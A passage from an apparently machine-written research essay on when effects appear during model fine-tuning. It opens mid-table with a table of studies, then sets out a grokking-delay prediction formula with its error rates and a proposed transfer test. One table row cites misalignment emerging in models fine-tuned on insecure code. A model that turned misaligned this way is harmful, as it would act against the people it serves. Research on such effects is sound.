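| O'Neill and colleagues | About 2 epochs | Validation loss starts rising | Business tasks | Four companies, similar |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Epochs 3–5 | Recall peaks, then falls | 100 Wikipedia pages | Larger page set, no fall |
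| *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* | Epochs 1–2 | Recall of old facts starts falling | Known and unknown facts | Known facts only, absent |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Step 100 | Later gains without training gains | RL on one problem | 1,209 problems, absent |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 93% of task learned | Misalignment appears | Insecure code | Five models, step varies |
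| Prakash and Dontabhaktuni | Step 9 | Probability of a word jumps | SmolLM-360M | LoRA, absent |
| Li and Sreedhar | Steps 925–3,500 | Pronoun rule disappears | Web text | Children's stories, absent |

### A prediction test

The strongest evidence for transfer would be a correct prediction made before the new run. Research on grokking comes closest. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* uses the squared parameter norm when the network has memorized its data, $V_{\text{mem}}$, and the lower value at which it generalizes, $V_\star$:

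$$T_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ corrects for AdamW. The researchers set $\kappa = 0.252$ and $V_\star = 2{,}501$ from one group of runs. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and a $V_{\text{mem}}$ of about 11,900, the formula predicts a delay of about 3,100 steps.

The formula predicted the delays in 26 other runs, which used new learning rates and decay strengths, with an average error of 17.7%, although the delays covered a 41-fold range. Repeated runs with identical settings already differed by about 20%. The average error was 18.0% when the test also included a different architecture and 23.3% when it also included other moduli, but it reached 67% for addition modulo 53. Any single step count applied to all the runs would be wrong by a factor of at least 6.4 ($\sqrt{41}$) for either the shortest or the longest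 delay, so the formula is clearly more accurate than a fixed threshold at the extremes.

This forecast is only partial, because $V_{\text{mem}}$ is unknown until the network has memorized its data. The constant $\kappa$ also varied about twofold between two versions of a two-layer transformer. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, made similar predictions for 60 seeds, with an average error of 34.6%.

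A test for pretrained circuits would start by defining the threshold in advance. It could be the first checkpoint at which the pretrained circuit, run alone, recovers less than half of the fine-tuned model's performance, provided that it stays below half afterwards. Researchers would measure this threshold on several tasks and models, varying the learning rate, decay strength, number of unique examples and number of epochs independently, with multiple seeds for each combination. They could then fit a simple rule such as

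$$\log T = a + b\log\eta + c\log\lambda + d\log N + eA,$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ is the number of unique examples and $A$ is the model's initial accuracy on the task.

To test transfer, researchers would publish the fitted rule before training on the held-out tasks and models. The main baseline would be the median step count from the original runs, applied unchanged to every new run. A second baseline would adjust that count only for learning rate and weight decay. The score should be the absolute value of $\log(T_{\text{predicted}}/T_{\text{observed}})$, which penalizes predicting double the observed value as much as predicting half of it.

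In some runs, the circuit will not reorganize before training ends. Dropping those runs would make thresholds look earlier and more regular than they are. When a run has not generalized by the final epoch, Ootani treats that epoch as a lower bound on the time it needs to generalize, and the same method would work here.

If the fixed step count predicts the new runs as well as the fitted rule does, duration alone is a useful guide. If the rule predicts better only for new learning rates and decay strengths, developers could use it to adjust a threshold within one task and model, but would have to measure the threshold again for each new combination of task and model. The rule's success on both new tasks and new models would be the first good evidence for a general threshold.
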